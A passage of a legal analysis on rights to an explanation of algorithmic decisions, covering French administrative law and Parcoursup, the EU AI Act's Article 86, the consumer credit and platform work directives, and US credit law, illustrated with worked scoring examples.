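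The May text was one of several drafts. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate from June, the member states had discussed five compromise texts since January, and the EU's heads of government wanted the legislation agreed before the end of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the ambassadors considered a further compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it, and agreed on their position two weeks later. The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to deal with and is expected to reach its position only in February, so the end-of-year deadline will pass before negotiations begin.

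## Decisions by public authorities and the duty to give reasons

A public authority needs a legal ground for a refusal and must tell the person what that ground is, whereas a bank may turn down a loan for almost any reason the law does not forbid. The authority's duty to give reasons applies whether an official or a program made the decision.

### The statement of reasons

A statement of reasons sets out the facts and the legal rules that led an authority to its decision. According to Bibal and colleagues, the Belgian law of 29 July 1991 requires the statement to be clear and precise and to reflect the real motives. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own institutions and agencies to give reasons, while national authorities follow national laws such as the Belgian one.

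The more discretion an authority has, the more it must explain. A university that gives a degree to everyone with enough credits need only state that the student has them. A public employer must justify its choice between two applicants in more detail, because no statute determines that choice.

Under EU public procurement law, a company whose admissible bid lost can ask for the winner's name and the relative advantages of the winning bid. The public buyer must therefore compare the losing bid with the winning one, whereas a lender that explains a refusal with Shapley values may choose whom to compare the applicant with.

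Judges have to do more. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005) and later cases that courts must adequately state the reasons for their judgments. They must also answer the parties' arguments, although under *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999) the level of detail depends on the case. Bibal and colleagues expect the same rules to apply to machine-produced judgments, because the rules cover any judgment, whoever or whatever writes it.

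### The four items in French law

France's data protection act of 1978 originally gave people a right to know and contest "the information and the reasoning" behind automated results used against them. That wording already distinguished the data from the decision model. According to *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), the right had almost fallen out of use by the early 1990s.

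A 2016 law brought back something similar for public authorities. Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration requires an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm to say so in the decision. The model notice in data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'obligation de mention explicite* also gives the algorithm's purpose and a link to its rules. The recipient of the decision can then ask for the rules and the main features of how the authority applied them.

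Article R. 311-3-1-2 lists what the authority must disclose on request. The table applies this list to the loan formula, as if the lender were a municipal fund that makes small loans to residents.

| Item in the article | In the loan example | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution to the decision | The software alone compared her score with the cut-off | System |
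| Data processed and their sources | Income, debts and address from her form, one missed payment from a credit register | Data |
| Parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, applied to her case | 120 points for income, −40 for the missed payment, −60 for debt, 10 for her address | Decision model |
| Operations carried out | Adding these points to 300 and comparing 330 with 350 | Decision model |

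No EU text discussed so far separates the duties as clearly. The article also avoids the usual confusion about "parameters" because it lists their weighting separately, so the word can only sensibly mean features such as income. A comparable duty for private decisions would be at the third of the four levels, since the applicant learns how the features combined in her own case.

The items on weighting and operations overlap for a weighted sum, but not for every model. A decision tree has no weights to disclose, and its operations are the questions on the applicant's path. A neural network's operations may be millions of multiplications. The authority must provide the information in an intelligible form. A printout of those multiplications would not meet this requirement, but the article does not specify what would.

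The list also has gaps. "Data processed" most naturally means the applicant's own data, so she could hardly use it to obtain the old loan records. She does not get test results or the reasons for including years at address either. The drafters may have been thinking of software that calculates a tax from fixed rules, which has no training data.

The French duty covers more decisions than the GDPR right to an explanation. In the explanatory note to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), the government stated that L. 311-3-1 also applies when a decision is based only partly on an algorithm. The fund would therefore have to disclose the four items even if an official had considered the score along with other evidence.

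The duty has two practical weaknesses. First, it does not apply where the law protects secrecy, including for the prevention of offences. Second, under the Journal officiel's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), an authority that ignores a request for a month is legally deemed to have refused it. The applicant can challenge the refusal, but without knowing the reasons for it.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

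In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The challengers argued that an authority with a self-learning algorithm could not know the rules behind its own decisions. In decision 2018-765 DC, the court upheld the law because it contained enough safeguards:

- The authority must disclose its use of the algorithm and, on request, the main features of how it applied it.
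- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it decides the appeal.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The court also held that the controller must define the rules and criteria in advance, and that the algorithm may apply only the law in force.

The controller must understand the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. The court concluded that authorities may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the controller's control and approval.

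If the municipal fund's software retrained itself every night on the latest repayments, a missed payment might lower an applicant's score by 40 points on Monday and 55 on Friday. The same applicant would then score 330 on Monday and 315 on Friday, without any official having chosen either weight. The fund could not rely on this software alone, but it could retrain the model every month if its staff checked and approved each new version.

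According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the 2018 decision excludes self-learning algorithms. The decision itself is narrower, since it excludes algorithms that revise their own rules, and a model that stays fixed after training does not do this. A fixed neural network could therefore pass that test and still fail the duty to explain "in detail". The Court of Justice of the EU has suggested that a few counterfactuals might satisfy the GDPR, but they would probably not satisfy this stricter wording.

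The French court also treats secrecy more strictly than the GDPR, under which a court or authority balances a trade secret against the person's interest in each case. Under the 2018 decision, an authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a protected secret. The authority can keep the secret by adding an official to the procedure, so it has a reason to add one even if that person changes very little.

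These limits were still in force when Ducros and colleagues updated their study in December 2025. They quote Article 47 of the current data protection act on the duty to control and explain the algorithm. The same article makes fully automated decisions subject to L. 311-3-1. Since July 2020, such decisions have been void if they lack the notice, as Etalab (2020), the French government's open-data service, explained to administrations.

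### University admissions and the Parcoursup exception

Before Parcoursup, France allocated university places through Admission post-bac (APB). The Conseil constitutionnel's commentary describes both systems and shows why admissions became the hardest test of these rules. For oversubscribed courses that were not allowed to select students, APB ranked candidates by school district, then by the order of their preferences and their family situation, and broke any remaining ties by lot. Candidates who complained received a standard reply that did not explain how the algorithm worked.

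In August 2017 the French data protection authority, CNIL, gave the ministry formal notice to end both the full automation and the breach of candidates' right of access. In December the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, annulled the ministry's circular on APB admissions. It found that nothing prohibited drawing lots as such, but that the statute listed the criteria exhaustively, so the ministry could use lots only exceptionally, to choose between a small number of candidates.

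This part of the court's reasoning concerned a missing legal ground, not APB's opacity. The ministry would still have lacked that ground even if it had published the whole algorithm.

Parcoursup replaced APB in 2018. A commission for each course now ranks the candidates, and a national algorithm sends out the offers, adjusting the order for quotas such as a minimum share of scholarship holders. The ministry published the national algorithm in May 2018, but it does not show why a commission ranked one candidate above another.

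Commissions often do part of that ranking with spreadsheets, known as local algorithms. In 2019 half of all courses used a spreadsheet supplied by the ministry. It multiplies a candidate's grades by coefficients the course chooses, and the commission must add a mark of its own after reading the file. This is a simple weighted sum, much like the loan formula, but candidates could not understand their ranking because the coefficients were secret.

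The special rule that protects the commissions' deliberations led to the secrecy. The rule treats a course as having met the general duties on algorithms if candidates can ask for the criteria, the method of examination and the educational reasons for the decision. Bibal and colleagues read the rule as leaving candidates without the last two of the four items.

In April 2020 the constitutional court read the provision less strictly. It held that rejected candidates can find out, on request, how the course ranked and weighted its general criteria, and that the answer may include the criteria used by a local algorithm. Candidates therefore have a right to part of the decision model, but only after a refusal. The court considered it disproportionate that everyone else had no access, so it required each institution to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state how far it had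 used algorithms.

The court accepted the remaining secrecy because the legislature regarded the choice of criteria as inseparable from the assessment of each candidate. France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, had argued in an earlier opinion that publishing the criteria and the way a commission applies them does not reveal what it thought of any candidate. That argument seems stronger than the legislature's, at least for coefficients that a commission fixes before it opens the files. The commission's mark for each file is much closer to a deliberation.

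By 2026 the published reports had become routine. A decree of February 2021 made them compulsory, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. According to guidance from the Académie de Lille, a regional education authority, the reports appear in December on the course pages for the next session, so they help the following year's candidates.

The reports have not settled the dispute. Courbon and Gumbs (2026), in *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, a parliamentary inquiry published in February, found that commissions generally use local algorithms, for instance to make a first selection, and that their ranking methods are not very transparent and often go beyond the criteria shown on the platform. The two members of parliament want courses to publish the algorithms, the stage at which they use them and any criterion that eliminates a candidate outright. This request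 suggests that the exception still applies.

The government defends the procedure by pointing to human involvement. Parcoursup (2026) reminded candidates in May that a commission, not the platform's algorithm, examines their files, but this reminder concerns the national algorithm and does not address complaints about the local ones. The ministry has also cited the 2020 ruling, in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, and a 2025 survey in which 53 per cent of pupils called the procedure transparent.

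### A correct prediction without a legal ground

A benefit refusal is a good test of Bibal and colleagues' view that the law requires a line of reasoning, not an account of the mathematics.

Suppose a benefits office pays a housing allowance to households with a monthly income below 1,800 euros. It has trained a model on past claims to predict which new ones do not qualify. The model has no data on partners' incomes, but it uses changes of address, irregular earnings and whether a second adult receives post at the claimant's home. It estimates an 85 per cent probability that one claimant does not qualify. The prediction is correct, because her partner moved in last March and together they earn 2,100 euros a month.

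The office could write to her:

> We have refused your claim because our model estimated an 85 per cent probability that you do not qualify. The main factors were two changes of address in two years and a second adult who receives post at your home.

This explains the model accurately, and the office could attach every weight. But it is not a statement of reasons, because no legal rule makes changing address a ground for refusal. It would also not help her much. If the second adult were a lodger whose income did not count, she would have a strong objection, but she would not know that household income was the issue.

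A proper statement could leave out the model altogether:

> The allowance is for households with a monthly income below 1,800 euros. Your partner has lived with you since March, and together you earn 2,100 euros. You therefore do not qualify.

She can now dispute the partner, the date, the sum or the income limit. Bibal and colleagues are right on this point, and the example also shows why public decisions differ from private ones. The formula and the cut-off fully explain why the lender refused the loan applicant, since it was free to choose both. The claimant also needs to know which rule entitled the office to refuse her.

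Bibal and colleagues discuss models that also try to supply the legal part. In 2017, Luo and colleagues built a neural network that predicts both the charges in a criminal case and the relevant articles of law. This would put an article number in the letter, but the network predicts the article from the facts, just as it predicts the charge, so the article may have played no part in the decision.

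In 2018, Li and colleagues described a program that predicts the outcomes of divorce cases using weighted logical rules extracted from earlier judgments. A person can follow the rules to the predicted outcome. This is closer to legal reasoning, although a rule found in past judgments is not necessarily a rule of law.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Bibal and colleagues describe the duty to give reasons as a duty to state the real motives for a decision. An explanation that makes sense to the claimant is not enough, because it may not be why the authority refused the claim. Language models have made this problem more pressing, since an authority can now generate a fluent legal justification for any result within seconds.

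Suppose the model flags 200 claims, of which 150 come from households above the income limit and 50 from households below it. An official might check the income on each flagged claim, refuse the 150 and pay the 50. Alternatively, the official might refuse all 200 and use software to find a legal ground for each refusal letter. The letters to the 50 households below the limit might then say that their documents were incomplete.

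Either office would send the claimant the same letter, and every statement in it would be true. But her income would be the real reason for the refusal only in the office that checked incomes. The other office based its decision on the score and would have refused her whatever she earned.

A court could not discover this from her letter, and the model's weights would not help much. The court would need information about the system, namely when the official looked up her income and what happened to the 50 claimants below the limit. The first of the four French items, the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution, covers roughly this, but an authority could respond with one sentence that is hard to check.

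The decision model matters more when the score is the reason for the decision. If the municipal fund has discretion over its loans and refuses everyone below 350 points, its real reason for refusing is the score. To state its reasons honestly, the fund would have to explain how the applicant came to score 330 and name the rule that allows it to use such a score. Whether the law requires an explanation of the model therefore depends on how much of the decision the authority left to the model.

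### Benefit checks in the French courts

France's family benefit offices score claimants by risk to decide whom to check, and officials then demand repayment of benefits they believe claimants should not have received. Ducros and colleagues collected 163 French court judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 that mention Article L. 311-3-1, and 161 of them concerned social benefits. One lawyer with a background in technology law represented the claimant in about 90 per cent of the cases.

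The usual argument was that the demand for repayment lacked the notice that an algorithm had been used. It succeeded once, on 6 December 2022, when the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise annulled a demand to repay housing benefit. The court found that the office had based its decision on an algorithm without mentioning it, and treated the omission as a formal defect that made the decision unlawful. The judgment cancelled only that decision and left the scoring system in place.

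The argument failed in the other cases, although the list of judgments shows that more than 60 claimants won at least partly on other grounds. The courts nearly always separated the score, which only selected a person for a check, from the demand, which an official made after examining the file. This distinction is sound for the office that really checks incomes, because there the score is the reason the official opened the file, not the reason the claimant owes money.

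The weakness is that courts seldom know which kind of office they are dealing with. In five judgments they criticised the claimant for not proving that an algorithm had played a part, although she should have learned this from the missing notice. Ducros and colleagues point out that French administrative courts do not normally demand evidence that only the other side can have.

The distinction also leaves the selection unexplained. If the model flags people who move house often, they will have to repay more mistaken benefits than people with the same mistakes who never move, even if each demand for repayment comes with a perfect statement of reasons. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the EU treated a credit score as a decision in its own right, so claimants might do better to challenge the scoring directly, as Ducros and colleagues suggest. Fifteen organisations have brought such a challenge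 before the Conseil d'État, which had not ruled when the study appeared.

Other courts also disagree with the Cergy-Pontoise court about the legal effect of a missing notice. In 37 judgments, they described the notice as only an aid to requesting information, so omitting it did not make the decision unlawful. France's specialised court for parking charges took the same view in May 2020, according to the CCSP's *Fiche d'analyse de la décision* (2020). Parliament added to the confusion in 2018 by expressly making decisions void for lack of a notice only if they were fully automated.

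Ducros and colleagues argue that a missing notice should count as a failure to give reasons, because someone who does not know about the algorithm cannot ask how it worked. They concede that the two duties are in different books of the code, and that an authority has to give reasons without being asked but discloses the four items only on request. The argument is convincing where the score was the basis for the decision, since the reasons are then incomplete without it. Where an official established the legal ground independently, the claimant already has the reasons for the demand, and the notice serves a different purpose.

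Asking for information has not worked well either. In 2023 the researchers' group sent requests about 14 algorithms used by public bodies and private companies, relying on the various French and European rights of access. It received six substantive replies, five of which were refusals. Only the public employment service disclosed anything, releasing the source code of a program that sorts jobseekers' emails by priority.

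## Explanation rights in the AI Act, consumer credit, platform work and United States credit law

The GDPR right to an explanation covers only decisions made without real human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU directives on consumer credit and platform work, and United States credit law also cover decisions that people make with the help of software, so an organisation cannot avoid these laws by adding a human reviewer. The laws differ in what they require organisations to explain.

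### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act mostly regulates AI systems as products, and the European Commission's original proposal gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The European Parliament proposed such a right in June 2023, and it became Article 86.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is in Annex III, so a lender would owe the applicant an explanation even if it had bought the formula from another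 firm.

Cotogni (2024), in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making*, welcomes Article 86's coverage of decisions that are not solely automated, because people tend to follow an algorithm's recommendation. The reviewer who approves 4 per cent of borderline applications could be an example. Cotogni also expects the harm requirement to be fairly easy to meet, since it depends partly on how the affected person sees the decision.

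Article 86 excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can add exceptions. It also does not cover systems that are exempt from the high-risk category because they do only narrow or preparatory tasks. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece, warns that companies might claim this exemption for systems that do not qualify. The risk is smaller for credit scores, because the Act never exempts an Annex III system that profiles people.

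A harder case is a loan officer who pastes an applicant's file into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether to lend. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a chatbot can count as high-risk if its provider markets it for a wide range of uses without consistently excluding high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the provider has properly excluded credit scoring, a lender that still uses the chatbot for it may take on the provider's duties. In both cases, the lender might have to explain a decision it based on a model it knows very little about.

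Article 86 sets no deadline for an answer and no penalty for failing to give one. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, argue that a missing explanation does not by itself make a private company's decision unlawful, because the Act regulates how organisations develop and use AI, not whether each decision is legal. The applicant could complain to a market surveillance authority, but the decision to refuse the application would stand.

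### Whether "main elements" include the learned model

The first part of Article 86 clearly requires system transparency. To describe the software's role, the lender would have to tell the applicant who scored 330 points that a reviewer decided her case and could have approved it. It is less clear whether the "main elements" of the refusal include how the formula produced her score.

BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, argues for a broad reading of the right to explanation in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations to cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs, how the deployer used them, and how it reached the outcome. This would include transparency of the system and decision model as well as the person's own data.

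BEUC relies mainly on the purpose of the right. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the GDPR right by asking what people need in order to contest a decision. BEUC applies the same approach to Article 86, which should help people decide whether to complain under Article 85 or bring a discrimination claim. Recital 171 supports this approach because, under it, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

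BEUC also points out that both laws use the word "meaningful". This is weaker evidence, because the GDPR requires meaningful information about "the logic involved", a phrase that Article 86 does not contain.

On a narrower reading, the deployer has to explain only its own decision, and the software's output is one input to it. The lender could tell the applicant that the software gave her 330 points, that staff decide applications between 325 and 349, and that the reviewer refused hers because the score was low and she had no guarantor. The lender would not have to explain how the software calculated the score, because that calculation would not be an element of the decision itself.

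The narrow reading fits the way the Act distributes information. A lender that bought the formula may never have seen its weights. Dirutigliano and Baldini criticise Article 86 because the provider knows how the model works but has no clear duty to help the deployer explain a decision, and a deployer with little bargaining power may be unable to obtain that help by contract.

The narrow reading would make the right almost useless when the score determines the decision. Telling applicants "Your score was too low" does not help them discover that one missed payment belonged to someone else. The better view is that Article 86 covers the learned model to the extent that the deployer relied on its output. If the reviewer simply followed the score, the lender should explain which features lowered it. If the reviewer would have refused anyone without a guarantor, the missing guarantor is the main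 element of the decision and the formula hardly matters.

Even then, the word "main" limits what the applicant can demand. She could reasonably expect to learn that her missed payment and debts counted against her, but probably not the exact weights. BEUC suggests that an explanation could also reveal that a system used biased data or that nobody had validated it properly. But Article 86 does not mention training data or tests, and the lender may not have that information.

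Cotogni tries to fill the gap with the Act's rules on technical documentation, logs and instructions for use, but Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to those documents. They are more useful for showing that a lender who has read the instructions should be able to say something about the score.

Dirutigliano and Baldini would include the data that significantly influenced the decision, the role of the key features, the rules behind the process and a causal account. In the causal account, the lender can show that the missed payment caused the low score, because the score rises by 40 points without it. The lender cannot show that living at an address for only two years causes people to default, since the model learned only that the two tend to go together. The applicant needs to know what caused her score to understand her refusal, and she might want evidence on whether a short time at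 an address causes default to argue that the address feature is unfair.

### What the GDPR leaves for Article 86

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). The GDPR is the most important such law. If the lender's software refuses the applicant without human involvement, she can already demand an explanation of the procedure and the result under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, so Article 86 adds little.

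Dirutigliano and Baldini believe that the GDPR and the AI Act were meant to work side by side, but they fear that the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling leaves few cases for Article 86 to cover, because high-risk systems almost always process personal data. They read the ruling as extending to decisions that are not solely automated. Their reading goes further than the judgment, which concerned a solely automated assessment. On a more cautious reading, Article 86 still covers cases with a real human decision-maker.

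AlgoSoc also sees these cases as the main use of the right, together with decisions that involve no personal data. Its examples include public bodies that use an algorithm to select people for fraud investigations. The right may not apply there, because the public body can argue that it based its decision on the official's investigation, an argument French courts have usually accepted for benefit checks.

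The duty of public authorities to give reasons does not make Article 86 redundant either. That duty often comes from national law, which does not trigger Article 86(3), and it concerns the legal ground for a decision rather than the software's role. Dirutigliano and Baldini conclude that an authority using a high-risk system should provide both a statement of reasons and the Article 86 explanation. The housing claimant whose partner had moved in could then learn both which income rule she failed to meet and what part the model played in the decision.

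Official guidance may settle some of this. In June 2026, the privacy association IAPP reported in *A view from Brussels* that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the core rules on high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable:

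| Part of the Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The Act in general | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same sections for AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said it delayed the sections because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed sections define high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendments did not postpone. On a literal reading, the applicant has therefore had a right to an explanation since August 2026.

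The European Commission took a different view while the amendments were still under negotiation. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states, it accepted that Article 86 might already apply but thought it would have no practical effect. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so nobody has a duty under Article 86.

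A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which has listed credit scoring from the start. But the annex depends on Article 6(2) for its legal effect. Without Article 6, the right would also have the odd result of covering more systems now than after December 2027, because that article contains the exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks.

The Commission's view is therefore better, although it concerned a proposal and does not bind the courts. Its later publications are consistent with this view. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 as the date for the rules on Annex III systems and does not mention an earlier start for Article 86. In practice, an applicant refused in December 2026 should rely on other laws.

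Under Article 111(2), the AI Act covers high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date only once their design changes significantly. According to the European Union, this exemption can also apply to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A lender that kept an old scoring system might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027. It is unclear whether retraining the formula, so that a missed payment lowers the score by 55 points instead of 40, would count as a significant design change. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

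### Consumer credit in the European Union

The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives a more useful right for consumer loans. Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a consumer can repay. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes the right to receive a clear and comprehensible explanation, to state her view, and to have the lender review both the assessment and the lending decision.

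The explanation must cover the logic, risks and significance of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The lender must tell consumers about the right. After a refusal, it must also tell the applicant that the assessment involved automated processing, where that is the case.

This right is broader than the GDPR's in two ways. The lender owes an explanation whenever automated processing was involved, even if a human reviewer made a genuine decision. The directive also entitles the consumer to a review in these cases, whereas Article 22(3) of the GDPR guarantees human intervention only after a solely automated decision.

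For the applicant with 330 points, the words "significance" and "effects" should require the lender to explain how the score influenced the reviewer, which is system transparency. The word "logic" should require it to explain how her data led to the score, which is decision-model transparency. Article 18 requires an explanation of her own assessment, so the lender should at least say which features lowered her score. A list of features should not be enough, though a lender might argue that it is because the directive's recitals mention the main variables.

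The reference to "risks" might cover only general risks, such as errors in the data, or it might also cover the risk that the model is wrong about a particular person. In the firm's test of the formula, half of the people it refused would have repaid. An applicant who knew that would have a good reason to ask for a review, but she could not learn it from her file or the formula. The wording does not clearly entitle her to the figure, but a court that interpreted the right to an explanation in light of the right to request a review would have grounds for ordering its disclosure.

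If the lender rejects her because of an entry in a credit database, Article 19 of the directive requires it to tell her the result of the search, which database it used and which categories of data it took into account. She would then know where to dispute the missed payment. The directive does not give her the training data, and she would still use the GDPR to obtain a full copy of her own data.

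Article 18 also bars lenders from basing the assessment on special categories of data, such as health data, and from taking data from social networks. If the explanation names the variables that counted, the applicant can check whether the lender broke this rule. The rule does not protect the newcomer with 335 points, because it does not prohibit the use of years at address.

Member states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. France, for example, adopted its rules by ordinance in September 2025. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that has missed the deadline, the applicant cannot rely directly on Article 18 against a private bank. A court there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the applicant might be able to claim compensation from the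 state.

Where the national rules are in place, Article 86 adds little for consumer lending, because the GDPR covers solely automated refusals and Article 18 covers those in which software only helps. Once Article 86 has practical effect, it will probably matter more for people turned down by an employer, a university or an insurer after a human review.

### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who find work through platforms such as food-delivery and taxi apps. It has separate articles requiring transparency before and after a decision. Most of the rights also apply to the genuinely self-employed.

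Suppose a delivery platform calculates a reliability score for its couriers:

score = 40 + 0.5 × percentage of offers accepted − 4 × late deliveries this month

The software flags any courier who scores below 70, and a manager decides whether to suspend the account. One courier accepted 80 per cent of offers and was late four times. Her score is 40 + 40 − 16 = 64, and the manager suspends her account.

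#### Information before the decision

Under Article 9 of the EU Platform Work Directive, a platform must tell a worker by the first working day that it uses automated systems and what kinds of decisions they take or support. It must disclose the categories of data, the main parameters and their relative importance, and how the worker's personal data or behaviour influences decisions. It must also give the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment.

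This requirement combines all three kinds of transparency, though for data it covers only categories. It also avoids a weakness of the rules on online rankings, because the platform must tell a courier how her behaviour affects decisions, not just that acceptance and punctuality are important. It would have to explain that late deliveries lower the score. It is doubtful that it must also reveal that each late delivery deducts 4 points, because "relative importance" can mean a ranking of the factors.

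The platform must also inform workers' representatives and, on request, the national authorities. It must give the representatives fuller information, including before it introduces a new system or makes important changes. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country normally has to pay for one.

#### Reasons after the decision

Article 11 gives the courier a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must provide a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, it must also give written reasons, without her having to ask, no later than the day the decision takes effect.

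The right to a conversation is unusual and could be more useful than a formula. If the platform tells the courier that four late deliveries led to her suspension, she can reply that two of them were late because the restaurant had not finished the food. Without those two, her score would have been 40 + 40 − 8 = 72, and the software would not have flagged her. She can ask for a review, and the platform must give her a reasoned written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

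Article 11 does not expressly require the platform to disclose the score of 64 or the threshold of 70, but the reasons would be hard to understand without them, because four late deliveries alone would not have led to a flag. A courier who accepted every offer and was late four times would have scored 74. Written reasons that mentioned only the late deliveries would therefore leave out part of why this courier was flagged.

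Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. A right to explanation limited to solely automated decisions would therefore miss the decisions that couriers most need explained. Article 11 covers them because it also applies to decisions that software only supported.

#### Effects on groups

Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives. Couriers can ask for the results. If the evaluation showed that couriers in one district were late twice as often because the restaurants there were slow, the suspended courier could use that finding to challenge the parameter itself. The loan applicant has no comparable right to obtain test results under the AI Act.

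But the evaluation need not include the training data, and its value depends on what the platform measures. An evaluation that reported only the average score for all couriers would not show the problem in that district. Representatives assisted by an expert could notice this more easily than a single courier who has just lost her income.

Article 11 does not protect people who also count as business users under Regulation 2019/1150, which gives them separate rights.

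Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law. As with consumer credit, a courier in a country that missed the deadline cannot rely on the directive alone against a private platform. She would still have her rights under the GDPR, including the right to a copy of her ratings and delivery records.

### Refusals of credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 to combat discrimination in lending, entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal. The detailed rules are in Regulation B and apply whether a loan officer, a points score or a neural network made the decision.

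A lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It can give its reasons at once or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has another 30 days to answer. The lender must give specific, principal reasons. It cannot just state that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score, so "your score was 330 and we lend from 350" would not be enough.

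If the lender in the example operated in the United States, it could send the applicant this notice:

> We refused your application for the following principal reasons: income, missed payments and length of residence.

She would learn more from this than from a general list, because the lender has to select the reasons that mattered in her case. She would still not learn the weights, how the features combined, or what would have been enough for approval. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. The commentary gives the example of a notice that states "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

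The newcomer with 335 points would benefit from seeing that factor on the notice, although he would have to guess that a longer stay was better. He could use it as a starting point for a discrimination claim. The notice would not include the number of other newcomers the lender had refused.

According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A lender may select the reasons by different methods, including comparing the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and the choice of method can change which reason comes first. But the lender must use factors it actually scored and may not leave out a principal reason because the applicant would find it strange.

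#### The circulars on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular on complex algorithms that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if their models are too complex for them to understand. A lender that cannot give such reasons may not use the model for the decision.

In the circular, the CFPB also noted that post-hoc explanation methods approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation. This is a serious obstacle for a lender that relies on LIME, which could miss the network's five-year threshold. The notice would then give specific reasons but wrongly omit years at address.

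Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons for adverse credit decisions, and some lenders treated the list as complete. In a second circular, issued in September 2023, the CFPB warned them not to pick the closest item if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender reduced someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would have to give details of the purchases that counted against her.

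The form works well for the loan formula because it has items for income, past payment problems, debt and length of residence. It works less well for a neural network that uses thousands of details from a bank account.

Both circulars explained how the CFPB understood existing duties in the Act and Regulation B, and neither was a binding rule. The requirement to give specific and accurate reasons therefore does not depend on the circulars remaining in effect. However, the CFPB could change how strictly it enforces that requirement, and a court could disagree with the agency about what counts as specific enough.

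#### What the reasons leave out

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require the lender to show the applicant her data, describe its system or tell her that a reviewer could have approved her. The notice above would be the same whether software or a committee refused her.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives the applicant some access to the data behind the decision. If the lender used a report from a credit agency, it must name the agency and disclose any credit score it used. She can then obtain a free copy of the report and dispute errors. This would help her find somebody else's missed payment recorded under her name, if it came from the agency rather than the lender's own records.

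The American approach has a practical advantage. Lenders must explain every refusal, so they have to build explanations into their ordinary procedures. Under the GDPR, the AI Act's Article 86 and Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, applicants have to know that they can ask for an explanation. Many may therefore never request one, even though it should be much more informative than the American notice.

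### The four rules and the three duties

The table covers only what each rule itself requires, so it leaves out rights to data under the GDPR and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A question mark means the rule's wording leaves real room for argument. None of the rules entitles the person to the training data.

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Data | System | Decision model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
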